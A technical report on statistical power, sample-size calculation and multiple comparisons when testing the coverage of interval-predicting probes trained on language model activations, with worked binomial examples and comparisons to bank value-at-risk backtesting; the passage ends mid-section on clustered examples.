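# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in coverage tests of neural network probes

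## Intervals read from network activations and the meaning of coverage

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from the internal activations of a larger neural network. Some probes return a range instead of a single guess, for instance 0.42 to 0.61 with 90% probability. A coverage test measures how often these ranges contain the true value, using examples where that value is known. With a small sample, the test often has too little statistical power to detect ranges that are too narrow. Multiple comparisons cause a second problem. An experimenter who tests many probes and keeps the one with the best result will tend to overrate it, because some of its lead is luck.

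### Activations and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then update these lists one after another. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the layers also carry information between token positions. The list at a given position after a given layer is the activation there. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, each activation holds 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. A probe can take any one of these activations as input, or several joined together.

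Suppose the text is a record of coin flips, and the experimenter drew the coin's bias (its chance of heads) at random between 0 and 1 before generating them. The text never states this bias, which is called a latent, but the best forecast of the next flip depends on it. To build a probe, the experimenter runs the network over many such texts, stores the activation at one layer and position, and fits a small model, often linear, to predict the bias from the activation. The network's weights stay fixed. Probes can also predict properties of text that doesn't exist yet. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes that use the activations of the input tokens to predict properties of an answer before the model generates it.

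### Probes that return a distribution

An ordinary linear probe returns one number. Bayesian linear regression gets a distribution out of it by treating the probe's weights as uncertain. Write $x$ for an activation, $z$ for the latent and $w$ for the weights, and assume $z = x^\top w + \varepsilon$, with normal noise $\varepsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$. Before any data, each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Stack the training activations in a matrix $X$ and their latents in a vector $\mathbf{z}$. After training, the weights have a normal distribution with covariance and mean

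$$\Sigma = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2}I\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma X^\top \mathbf{z}.$$

The prediction for a new activation $x_*$ is then normal, with mean $x_*^\top\mu$ and variance $x_*^\top\Sigma x_* + \sigma^2$. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. The first term of the variance is uncertainty about the weights, which grows when the new activation points in a direction that is poorly represented in the training set. The second is noise that more training data cannot remove. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, use this regression to predict each layer of a language model from the one before. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) applies it to the learned features of a network,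 under the name "neural linear model". The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions. If the noise is larger for some inputs than for others, the intervals for those inputs will be too narrow, and nothing in the output will indicate this.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses one as a distribution over yes-or-no classifiers of activations, so each activation gets a spread of possible probabilities of "yes". When that spread averages 0.5, it may be bunched around 0.5 because nearby training examples have conflicting labels, or piled up near 0 and 1 because there are no training examples nearby. The probe gave a 57% probability that an olive is a fruit, with little uncertainty about that figure, and a 91% probability that an olive on a tree is a "blicket",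 a made-up word, with high uncertainty. GPP gives a spread over a probability, but for a numerical latent, Gaussian process regression gives an interval for the latent itself.

Quantile regression estimates the ends of the interval directly. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue, concatenated the final-token activations of its last eight layers, and trained a probe to output seven quantiles of the model's next number, including the 5% and 95% quantiles. For a quantile level $\tau$, their training loss is $\tau$ per unit when the outcome lies above the predicted quantile and $1-\tau$ per unit when it lies below. At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nineteen times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so expected loss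 is lowest at the point with 95% of outcomes below it. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution. On synthetic series, the 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of outcomes. Those outcomes were numbers sampled from the language model, so the result shows how well the probe reads the model's forecast, which may still be inaccurate.

Conformal prediction works with any probe and sets the width of its intervals from errors on fresh data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the simplest method, which trains the probe on one set of examples and records its absolute errors on a separate calibration set of, say, 99 examples. The interval for each new case is the prediction plus or minus $q$, the 90th smallest of those errors. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any rank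 among the 100 errors, so it is no larger than $q$ with probability at least 90%. A variant starts from the lower and upper bounds given by a quantile regression and moves both outward or inward by an amount found in the same way. The guarantee holds even when the probe is badly wrong. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) contrasts this with Bayesian intervals, which are often poorly calibrated when the model is wrong.

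Conformal intervals still need a coverage test, because their guarantee is an average over calibration sets and the experimenter has only one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with 99 calibration examples and no tied errors, the coverage of the finished probe follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so one such probe may cover 87% and another 93%. The guarantee also lapses if the experimenter uses the calibration set to choose between two models. Choosing between layers this way has the same effect, and *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which builds conformal prediction sets on the activations of language models, treats the layer as a setting to choose.

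### Coverage, and a count of ten

A credible interval is a range that the probe says contains the latent with a stated probability, called the nominal level. (Statisticians reserve the term for Bayesian methods, but this report uses it for all the intervals above.) Coverage is the long-run share of cases in which the interval contains the latent. Undercoverage means that coverage is below the nominal level because the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, so the probe is overconfident. The nominal level is based on the probe's assumptions, so it can differ from coverage if those assumptions are wrong. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that Bayesian intervals do not in general guarantee that the two agree.

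Nobody can observe the long run. What a test yields is observed coverage on $n$ held-out examples, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training or recalibrating the probe. If the interval for case $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$,

$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i, \qquad H_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } l_i \le z_i \le u_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Ten invented cases from the coin example, with nominal 90% intervals:

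| Case | True bias | Interval | $H_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.22–0.47 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.60–0.83 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.55–0.77 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.02–0.19 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.49–0.72 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.33–0.58 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.71–0.90 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.38 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.44–0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.68–0.91 | 1 |

Observed coverage is 8/10, or 80%. Both misses are narrow, but a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one. The 80% result does not show that the probe is overconfident. By a binomial calculation, a probe whose true coverage is exactly 90% would score eight or fewer out of ten about 26% of the time. A probe whose true coverage is only 80% would score nine or ten about 38% of the time, and its overconfidence would go unnoticed.

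### What average coverage leaves out

Coverage in this sense is an average over the mix of cases the experimenter sampled. Suppose half the coin records are short and half are long, and the intervals cover 82% of the short ones and 98% of the long ones. Average coverage is then 90%, exactly the nominal level, even though the intervals for short records are overconfident.

Average coverage is also specific to the population tested. When Piskorz and colleagues tested probes on real-world time series, the 90% intervals covered 88.5% of outcomes for a probe trained on data from the same collections, 82.1% when the test series came from collections absent from training, and 67.7% for a probe trained only on synthetic data. On series shorter than 10 or longer than 20 numbers, coverage was further from the nominal level for a probe trained only on lengths of 10 to 20 than for one trained on lengths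 of 3 to 40.

With only a handful of subgroups, computing a separate $q$ within each one corrects the coverage there. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* describes this for classes of label. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every single input, for all possible data, must return intervals of infinite expected length. No finite sample contains a second case with exactly the same activation, so the data can never rule out that the latent behaves unusually at that one point. A coverage test can still be run on subgroups, though with fewer examples in each.

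A probe can have good average coverage without using the network's activations. If coin biases are uniform between 0 and 1, a probe that always returns the interval 0.05 to 0.95 has exactly 90% coverage, but it misses every coin with a bias of 0.97. Its intervals are 0.9 wide, whereas an exact Bayesian calculation from 100 evenly split flips gives a 90% interval about 0.16 wide. A coverage figure therefore means little without the typical interval width. Alternatively, one can use a proper scoring rule, which Haußmann and colleagues describe as penalising both overconfidence and needless vagueness in a single number. The quantile loss above does this.

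### Yes-or-no latents

Some latents have only two values, such as whether a statement is true. An interval is then of little use, and the probe returns a probability instead. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), for example, trains linear probes on last-token activations to give the probability that a language model's verdict is correct, and picks the layer by performance on validation data. The property to check in such a probe is calibration: among all the cases given 70%, about 70% should turn out "yes". The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), computed in bins. Sort the $n$ cases into $K$ bins by stated probability. Let bin $k$ hold $n_k$ cases, with average stated probability $\bar{p}_k$ and observed share of "yes" $\bar{y}_k$. Then

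$$\text{binned ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_k - \bar{p}_k\bigr|.$$

Suppose one bin holds 60 cases with an average predicted probability of 0.9, and 48 of them are "yes". A second bin holds 40 cases with an average of 0.3, and 12 of them are "yes". The observed frequencies are 0.8 and 0.3, so the binned ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

The uninformative probe is a problem here too, since one that always returns the overall share of "yes" is perfectly calibrated. Binning can also hide large errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a predictor whose outputs are all very close to 0.5, although each case is certain to be "yes" or certain to be "no". With two bins split at 0.5, each bin contains an even mix of the two kinds, so the binned ECE is almost zero, while the error without bins is 0.5. On finite samples the estimate also tends to be too high, and simulation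 studies have measured this bias.

Coverage concerns a set of values at one nominal level, while calibration concerns stated probabilities across their whole range, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. Coverage also applies to labels if the probe returns a set of them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses conformal prediction to turn raw probe scores into label sets that contain the right label with a chosen probability. A set with several labels indicates uncertainty.

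### Testing for undercoverage

A statistical test starts from a claim that the data might contradict, called the null hypothesis. In a coverage test, the claim is usually that the intervals cover the true value at least 90% of the time. The experimenter decides in advance how few intervals must contain the true value for the test to reject the claim. A false rejection occurs when a probe that meets the claim fails the test by chance, and the threshold is conventionally set to keep the probability of this at or below 5%. Power is the probability that the test rejects the claim when true coverage falls short by a given amount. TIBCO's *Power Analysis and Sample Size Calculation in Experimental Design*, a software manual, gives 80% as the customary minimum for power.

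With ten cases, the 5% limit allows rejection only at six hits or fewer, which happens to a probe with exact 90% coverage 1.3% of the time. Against a probe with 80% coverage, the power of this rule is 12%. Even at 50% coverage, where the intervals are hopeless, the test lets the probe through about one time in six. (These are binomial calculations; how many examples would be enough needs a calculation of its own.)

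In most research, low power hurts the researcher. A drug trial aims to reject the hypothesis of no effect, and a trial that is too small will probably miss a real one. But low power helps a researcher who wants to show that a probe's intervals are sound, because the null hypothesis is the result they hope for. TIBCO calls this accept-support testing, and observes that practices considered rigorous elsewhere favour the researcher's theory here. Lowering the permitted rate of false rejections from 5% to 0.1% means the ten-case test rejects only at four hits or fewer, and its power against 80% coverage drops from 12% to under 1%. *Research Hypothesis as Null Hypothesis*, a page from an online textbook, makes the same point with a factory's stated candy weight. If the weight passes the test, the test's power matters and its significance level does not.

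A pass is therefore weak evidence that a probe has the right coverage unless the test was likely to reject a probe that didn't. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the belief that a nonsignificant result supports the hypothesis as a common misreading of statistics. The P value is the probability of data at least as far from the hypothesis as those observed, if the hypothesis and every other assumption held, including that nobody chose the result for presentation because of how it came out. For eight hits in ten, the P value is the 26% given above, but the same result fits a true coverage of 75% at least as well. With a very large sample, the test will reject a probe whose true coverage is 89.5%, even though that is close enough to 90% for any practical use. In both cases, a range of plausible values for the coverage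 is more informative than a pass or fail.

Published probe studies seldom use only one probe. A study of 10 latents in a 32-layer network, with one probe for each layer and latent at the final token, has 320 probes, or 32 per latent. Suppose all of them return nominal 90% intervals. If every probe had exactly 90% coverage and was tested at a 5% false rejection rate, about 16 would fail by chance. A researcher who instead reports the layer with the best observed coverage for each latent is picking the luckiest of 32 results.

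## Calculating how many held-out examples a coverage test needs

A coverage test on ten held-out examples has a 12% chance of detecting a probe whose nominal 90% intervals cover only 80% of cases. Raising that chance to the customary 80% takes about 80 examples, or about 1,500 if the intervals cover 88% of cases. These binomial calculations assume independent examples. When several examples come from the same text, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of examples, so the experimenter needs more.

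### The one-sided test and its formula

A probe's intervals have nominal level $c$ and true coverage $q$. The null hypothesis is that $q \ge c$, and the test rejects it when too few intervals contain the latent. Among probes that satisfy the hypothesis, one with $q = c$ is the most likely to fail by chance, so a cutoff that limits its failure rate to 5% does the same for the others.

With $n$ examples, observed coverage is roughly normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$ if true coverage is $c$ and $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$ if it is $q$. Let $z_\alpha$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate (1.645 for 5%), and $z_\beta$ the value it exceeds with probability equal to one minus the power (0.842 for 80% power). The cutoff must lie $z_\alpha$ standard deviations below $c$, to limit false rejections, and $z_\beta$ standard deviations above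 $q$, to give the desired power:

$$c - z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}} \;=\; q + z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left[\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{c(1-c)} + z_\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{c-q}\right]^2.$$

To distinguish 90% coverage from 80%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4 = 0.83. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives 68.9, so the test needs 69 examples.

Because the gap $c-q$ is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the required sample. Converting the gap into an error in interval width helps in deciding how small a gap to test for. If the errors are normal and centred on the prediction, a nominal 90% interval is 22% too narrow when its coverage is 80%, 12% too narrow at 85%, and 5% too narrow at 88%. An experimenter who can tolerate a 5% error in width does not need a sample large enough to detect it.

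Stricter standards require more examples. The formula gives 253 examples for distinguishing 90% coverage from 85%. Raising the power to 90% increases that to 362. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% instead, as someone testing many probes might, increases it to 399.

### Exact tails, and why power moves in steps

The normal approximation is slightly optimistic. Exact binomial tails give the following at a 5% error limit:

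| Nominal level | True coverage | Approximate $n$ for 80% power | Exact error rate at that $n$ | Exact power at that $n$ | Smallest $n$ with exact power of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 69 | 4.0% | 75.0% | 78 |
| 90% | 85% | 253 | 4.7% | 78.1% | 270 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,471 | 4.8% | 78.8% | 1,510 |
| 95% | 90% | 150 | 3.9% | 74.6% | 169 |
| 95% | 93% | 822 | 3.8% | 75.1% | 855 |

The approximation treats the cutoff as continuous, but the number of misses is always whole. With 69 examples, a probe with exact 90% coverage has 11 or more misses 8.0% of the time and 12 or more 4.0% of the time. To keep its error rate within 5%, the test has to use a cutoff of 12, and having an error rate of 4.0% instead of 5% reduces its power. Adding $1/(c-q)$ to the approximate answer corrects for this. The results are 79, 273, 1,521, 170 and 872, each slightly more than the exact minimum.

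Because the cutoff must be a whole number of misses, adding one example can reduce the test's power. With 79 examples, the test rejects at 13 or more misses, with an error rate of 4.9% and 82.2% power against 80% coverage. With 80 examples, 13 or more misses would occur 5.4% of the time under the null hypothesis. The cutoff therefore moves to 14, which lowers the error rate to 2.7% and power to 75.3%. Power then rises with each added example until the cutoff moves again. For this pair of coverages, it stays above 80% only from 89 examples onward. An experimenter who can adjust the sample size should therefore compute exact power for several nearby sizes and choose one just before the cutoff increases.

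### What a given sample can detect

Often the number of labelled examples is already fixed. The question is then how bad a probe's coverage must be before the test has an 80% chance of noticing. By exact binomial calculation, again at a 5% error limit:

| Examples | Misses that fail a 90% probe | Highest coverage detected with 80% power | Misses that fail a 95% probe | Highest coverage detected with 80% power |
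|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 75.9% | 6 | 84.6% |
| 100 | 16 | 81.2% | 10 | 87.7% |
| 200 | 28 | 84.1% | 16 | 90.5% |
| 500 | 62 | 86.4% | 34 | 92.3% |
| 1,000 | 117 | 87.5% | 63 | 93.1% |
| 2,000 | 223 | 88.3% | 117 | 93.7% |

With 100 examples, a test reliably detects that a probe has missed its 90% coverage target only when coverage falls almost nine points short. The last thousand examples in the table reduce the smallest reliably detectable shortfall by less than one point. The same calculation applies to subgroups, so a test set of 1,000 examples split evenly among ten types of text, with 100 per type, can reliably detect only large shortfalls within each type.

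### Intervals for observed coverage

Three methods are common for putting a confidence interval around a proportion such as observed coverage. The Wald interval takes observed coverage $\hat{C}$ and adds and subtracts $z\sqrt{\hat{C}(1-\hat{C})/n}$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Wilson interval instead contains every coverage value $C$ for which $|\hat{C}-C| \le z\sqrt{C(1-C)/n}$, so the standard deviation comes from the value under test. Solving that inequality gives

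$$\frac{\hat{C} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{C}(1-\hat{C})}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial tails. Its lower end is the coverage at which a result at least as high as the one observed has probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the coverage at which a result at least as low has probability 2.5%.

| Hits | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
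|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 55.2–104.8% | 49.0–94.3% | 44.4–97.5% |
| 86 of 100 | 79.2–92.8% | 77.9–91.5% | 77.6–92.1% |
| 50 of 50 | 100–100% | 92.9–100% | 92.9–100% |

The Wald interval extends above 100% in the first row and has zero width in the last. It is also overconfident. With 50 examples and a true coverage of 90%, a nominal 95% Wald interval contains the true coverage only 87.9% of the time, while the other two intervals contain it 97.0% of the time.

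The Wilson interval can fall below its stated confidence when true coverage is near 100%. If a probe's 99% intervals have a true coverage of 99%, the Wilson interval from 50 examples contains that value 91.1% of the time, against 98.6% for Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson is somewhat wider but never falls below its stated confidence, so it is the safer default for high nominal levels and small samples.

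Simulations of bank risk models favour the Wilson approach over the Wald approach for testing as well. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) compared a Wald test with a score test, which is the test version of the Wilson interval. The score test controlled false rejections better and had slightly more power.

An interval can also show that coverage is too high. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, simulated 500 repetitions of a procedure designed to cover at least 95% of the time. It succeeded in all 500, which gives a Wilson interval of 99.2% to 100% for its coverage. They interpreted this as consistent with a conservative procedure, not as evidence that coverage is exactly 95%.

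### Showing that coverage is adequate

Suppose a probe's 90% intervals contain the latent in 86 of 100 cases. The probe passes the coverage test, because it has 14 misses and the test fails a probe only at 16 or more. But the Clopper–Pearson interval for its coverage runs from 77.6% to 92.1%, so the data are consistent with both the nominal 90% coverage and a miss rate more than twice the nominal 10%.

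To support the claim that coverage is adequate, the experimenter has to make inadequacy the null hypothesis. This means choosing, before seeing the results, the lowest coverage that would be acceptable. Call it $b$. The test then tries to reject "coverage is at most $b$", and does so when misses are rare enough. (In medicine, a trial with this design is called a non-inferiority trial.) The sample-size formula is the earlier one with the roles exchanged:

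$$n = \left[\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{b(1-b)} + z_\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-b}\right]^2.$$

With $b$ = 88% and a true coverage of 90%, this gives 1,549 examples. With 1,550 examples, the exact rule allows at most 164 misses, so observed coverage must be at least 89.4% to show that true coverage is above 88%. A probe whose true coverage is exactly 90% passes the test 79% of the time.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on both the true coverage and the bound. An 80% chance of passing the test takes 6,366 examples if the true coverage is 89%, but only 364 if it is 92%. If the true coverage stays at 90% and the bound is loosened to 85%, the test needs 283. A developer can therefore test with far fewer examples by making the intervals slightly too wide, although wider intervals are less informative.

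The conventional test needs 1,471 examples to distinguish 90% coverage from 88%, and the reversed test needs 1,549. With only 50 examples, however, the conventional test passes a probe with 88% coverage 93% of the time, while the reversed test passes a probe with exactly 90% coverage only 3.4% of the time, because it allows at most one miss. The reversed test therefore makes good calibration harder to claim when data is scarce, which gives researchers who hope to make that claim a reason to collect more.

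The 88% bound is a judgement about how much overconfidence matters in use. No calculation can supply it, so critics can fairly call it arbitrary. The conventional test also involves this judgement, because its sample size determines the smallest fault it can detect, whether or not anyone chose that threshold deliberately. The reversed test does not detect intervals that are far too wide. Ruling out coverage above 92% requires a second test, and passing both with 80% probability when true coverage is 90% takes about 2,100 examples.

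### Backtesting of bank risk forecasts

Banks and their supervisors have faced the same problem for three decades. A bank's risk model forecasts a "value-at-risk", a loss that the next day's trading loss should exceed with a stated probability, usually 1%. At 1%, the forecast is a one-sided interval with a nominal level of 99%, and a day with a larger loss is a miss. Backtesting compares the forecasts with the losses that followed.

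Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, introduced the standard test. It compares how well two miss rates explain the data: the promised rate $p$ and the observed rate $\hat{p} = m/n$, where $m$ is the number of misses. In the notation used here, the likelihoods that *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) sets out give the statistic

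$$LR = 2\left[m\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{p} + (n-m)\ln\frac{1-\hat{p}}{1-p}\right].$$

If the model is right and the sample is large, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. *GARCH-UGH* (2021), which applies the test to forecasts of extreme losses, gives the rule of rejecting the model when the statistic exceeds that distribution's quantile for the chosen error rate, which is 3.84 at 5%.

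For a probe with nominal 90% intervals and 100 examples, 16 misses give a Kupiec statistic of 3.45, which passes, and 17 give 4.60, which fails. Four or fewer misses also fail, because the test also rejects excessive coverage. Testing in both directions reduces its power to detect overconfidence. If true coverage is 85%, Kupiec's test rejects only 33% of the time, and the one-sided exact test, which rejects at 16 or more misses, still rejects only 43% of the time. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that the tests then available to regulators often had low power and could therefore classify inaccurate models as acceptable.

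High nominal levels make the problem worse, since misses are the informative events and a 99% model should produce only two or three in a year. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, built backtesting into its capital rules with its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the exact error probabilities for 250 trading days, about one year:

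| Misses that fail the model | Accurate model (99%) fails | 98% model passes | 97% model passes | 95% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 6 or more | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% | 1.3% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | below 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A model with 98% coverage misses twice as often as the promised 99% allows, yet it passes more than half the time under the only rule with an error rate close to 5%. By the sample-size formula, it takes 236 days to tell 99% coverage from 97%, and 793 days, over three years, to tell 99% from 98%.

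The Basel Committee concluded that no single cutoff keeps both kinds of error low, so it uses three zones. Up to four misses is green. Five to nine is amber, which means the result could come from either an accurate or an inaccurate model, and the supervisor asks the bank for more information. Ten or more is red, and supervisors presume that the model is faulty. The multiplier for the bank's capital requirement rises with each miss in the amber zone, from 1.70 at five to 1.92 at nine, and reaches 2.00 in the red zone.

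Experimenters who study probes could also use the middle category. They could run the conventional test and the reversed one on the same data, and report "too narrow", "adequate" or "undecided". With a few hundred examples, the result for many probes would be "undecided".

### Testing several levels at once

Counting how many latents fall inside their intervals at one nominal level ignores how far inside or outside each one fell, so it can miss a badly shaped distribution. Suppose a probe reports a normal distribution with the right standard deviation, but its errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so that most are small and a few are very large. Its 95% intervals would cover 95.7% of cases, and the probe would probably pass a test at that level. But its 50% intervals would cover 67% of cases, and its 99% intervals would cover 97.9%, with about twice the nominal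 number of misses.

Kratz and colleagues studied this fault in risk models. They chose $N$ nominal levels from 97.5% upward, which divide the possible losses into $N+1$ cells. With $N=4$, the levels are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. An accurate model predicts what share of days should fall into each cell, and the test compares the observed counts with those shares. The simplest version is Pearson's statistic,

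$$S = \sum_{j} \frac{(O_j - n\pi_j)^2}{n\pi_j},$$

where $O_j$ is the count in cell $j$ and $\pi_j$ its predicted share. They also tried Nass's correction of it, which is more reliable when cells are nearly empty, and a likelihood-ratio test that looks only for a shift or a stretch of the predicted distribution.

In their simulations, the model used a normal distribution for losses, while the true losses had heavier tails with the same mean and variance. At the 97.5% level, the model's forecast was 1.96 and the correct values were between 1.84 and 2.04, so tests at that level alone had very little power even with 2,000 observations. Tests with four or more levels had much more power. Against a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the hardest case, the likelihood-ratio test exceeded 70% power with 2,000 observations and four levels, or with 1,000 observations and 16 levels. Against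 a skewed distribution with three degrees of freedom, all three tests exceeded 70% power with 1,000 observations and four levels.

Pearson's test produced too many false rejections with about eight or more levels, because the expected cell counts became too small. Nass's version kept the false rejection rate close to 5%. Extra levels also did little for the smallest sample. With 250 observations, no test reached 35% power in the hardest case, even with 64 levels.

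The gain from testing several levels also depends on the kind of fault. If a probe's distribution has the right shape but is 15% too narrow, its 90% intervals cover about 84%. By a chi-squared approximation, a two-sided test at the 90% level alone then needs about 183 examples for 80% power, while Pearson's test on the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% levels together needs about 205, because it is also sensitive to patterns of error that this probe does not have. Several levels are worth testing when the shape of the distribution is in doubt, as it should be for a probe that assumes normal noise. As more levels are added, the test ends up using the exact position of each latent within its predicted distribution, which is also the idea behind rank tests.

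### Sequential tests with e-values

All of these tests fix the sample size in advance. An experimenter who checks the result after every batch and stops at the first rejection will exceed the 5% error rate, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. Stopping early is still attractive when labels are expensive.

Sequential tests based on e-values permit it. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from data, with an average of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout of a fair or unfavourable bet. For nominal 90% intervals, let a stake of one unit pay 10 if the next interval misses and nothing if it hits. If misses occur at most 10% of the time, the stake returns at most one unit on average. Starting with a wealth of 1, the experimenter stakes a fraction $\lambda$ on each case, so that wealth after case $i$ is

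$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1-\lambda+\lambda Y_i), \qquad Y_i = \begin{cases}10 & \text{if the interval misses}\\ 0 & \text{if it hits.}\end{cases}$$

Under the null hypothesis, the probability that such wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (Ville's inequality, 1939). Rejecting the null as soon as wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, however often the experimenter looks.

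With $\lambda = 1/9$, the best fixed stake if true coverage is 80%, each miss doubles the wealth and each hit multiplies it by 8/9. The ten coin records from earlier, with two misses, would leave a wealth of 1.56. Based on the average growth of log wealth, a test at 80% true coverage takes an average of between 67 and 84 cases to reach a wealth of 20. The fixed-size test needs 78 cases and still fails to reject one time in five. A sequential test with no limit on the number of cases eventually rejects every time, but some runs last much longer than the average.

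The number of cases needed depends heavily on the stake. If coverage is 85%, the same bets need between 777 and 957 cases on average, while bets tuned to 85% need between 245 and 278. Since nobody knows the true coverage beforehand, practical versions of the test set each stake using the results so far.

Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, worked out sample sizes for a test of this kind in September 2026. Their test concerns expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, and not coverage, so their numbers do not carry over directly to probes. In one set of simulations, losses were normal and the forecasts of value-at-risk and expected shortfall were both too low by the same factor. For 80% power they found:

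| Forecast as a share of the true risk | Worst 5%, threshold 3.5 | Worst 5%, threshold 20 | Worst 1%, threshold 3.5 | Worst 1%, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 59 | 46 | 84 |
| 70% | 92 | 163 | 147 | 276 |
| 80% | 197 | 355 | 384 | 653 |
| 90% | 974 | 1,610 | 1,708 | 2,861 |

The required sample size here also grows roughly with the inverse square of the shortfall. For 80% power at the lower threshold, Oestmann and Dickhaus suggest a sample of at least 18 divided by the squared shortfall, and warn that small shortfalls may need more.

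A threshold of 20 guarantees an error rate of at most 5% for any distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. In simulations with correct forecasts and up to 1,000 observations, wealth reached 20 in fewer than 0.2% of runs, so this threshold is conservative. The threshold of 3.5 comes from a rule of thumb for a 5% test. It produced false rejections in 2.9% to 3.7% of runs, but no theorem guarantees its error rate in other settings. In the table, a threshold of 20 requires about 1.7 to 1.9 times as many observations as 3.5.

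Less favorable conditions than normally distributed losses sharply raised the number of observations needed. When losses followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and forecasts were 90% of the true risk, 6,000 observations (about 24 years of trading days) were too few for 80% power at the 1% level. Faults that came in bursts also went undetected when each stake depended on the whole history, because long stretches of good forecasts diluted the evidence. In one such simulation, wealth reached 20 in 2.8% of runs when stakes were based on the full record and in 18.8% when they were based on the last 50 observations. A probe that is overconfident on only one stretch of its test data would be hard to detect for the same reason.

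## Dependent examples and variation between trained probes

The sample sizes above assume that held-out examples are independent, which is often untrue in probe studies. A text of 100 tokens gives 100 activations that share one latent, and an experimenter may run the probe on ten sampled answers to the same question. If the interval at token 80 misses the coin's bias, the interval at token 81 will probably miss it too, because the bias is the same and the network has seen only one more flip. The second miss therefore adds very little information. Statisticians call a group of related examples like this a cluster.

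### The design effect

Suppose a test has $k$ clusters of $m$ cases each, so that $n = km$, and the probe's true coverage is $C$. Each hit has variance $C(1-C)$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two hits in the same cluster, and assume that separate clusters are independent. A cluster contains $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs of cases, so its number of hits has variance

$$m\,C(1-C) + m(m-1)\,\rho\,C(1-C).$$

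Adding this up over $k$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of observed coverage:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat C) = \frac{C(1-C)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The bracket is the design effect, and $n$ divided by it is the effective sample size. Neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones. When the correlation varies between pairs in this way, $\rho$ is its average over all pairs in a cluster. If clusters differ in size, $\sum m_c^2/n$ replaces $m$, which gives long texts more weight than an ordinary average would.

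Take 302 questions with ten sampled answers each, a design from a forecasting study by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. The value of the 3,020 answers depends on the correlation:

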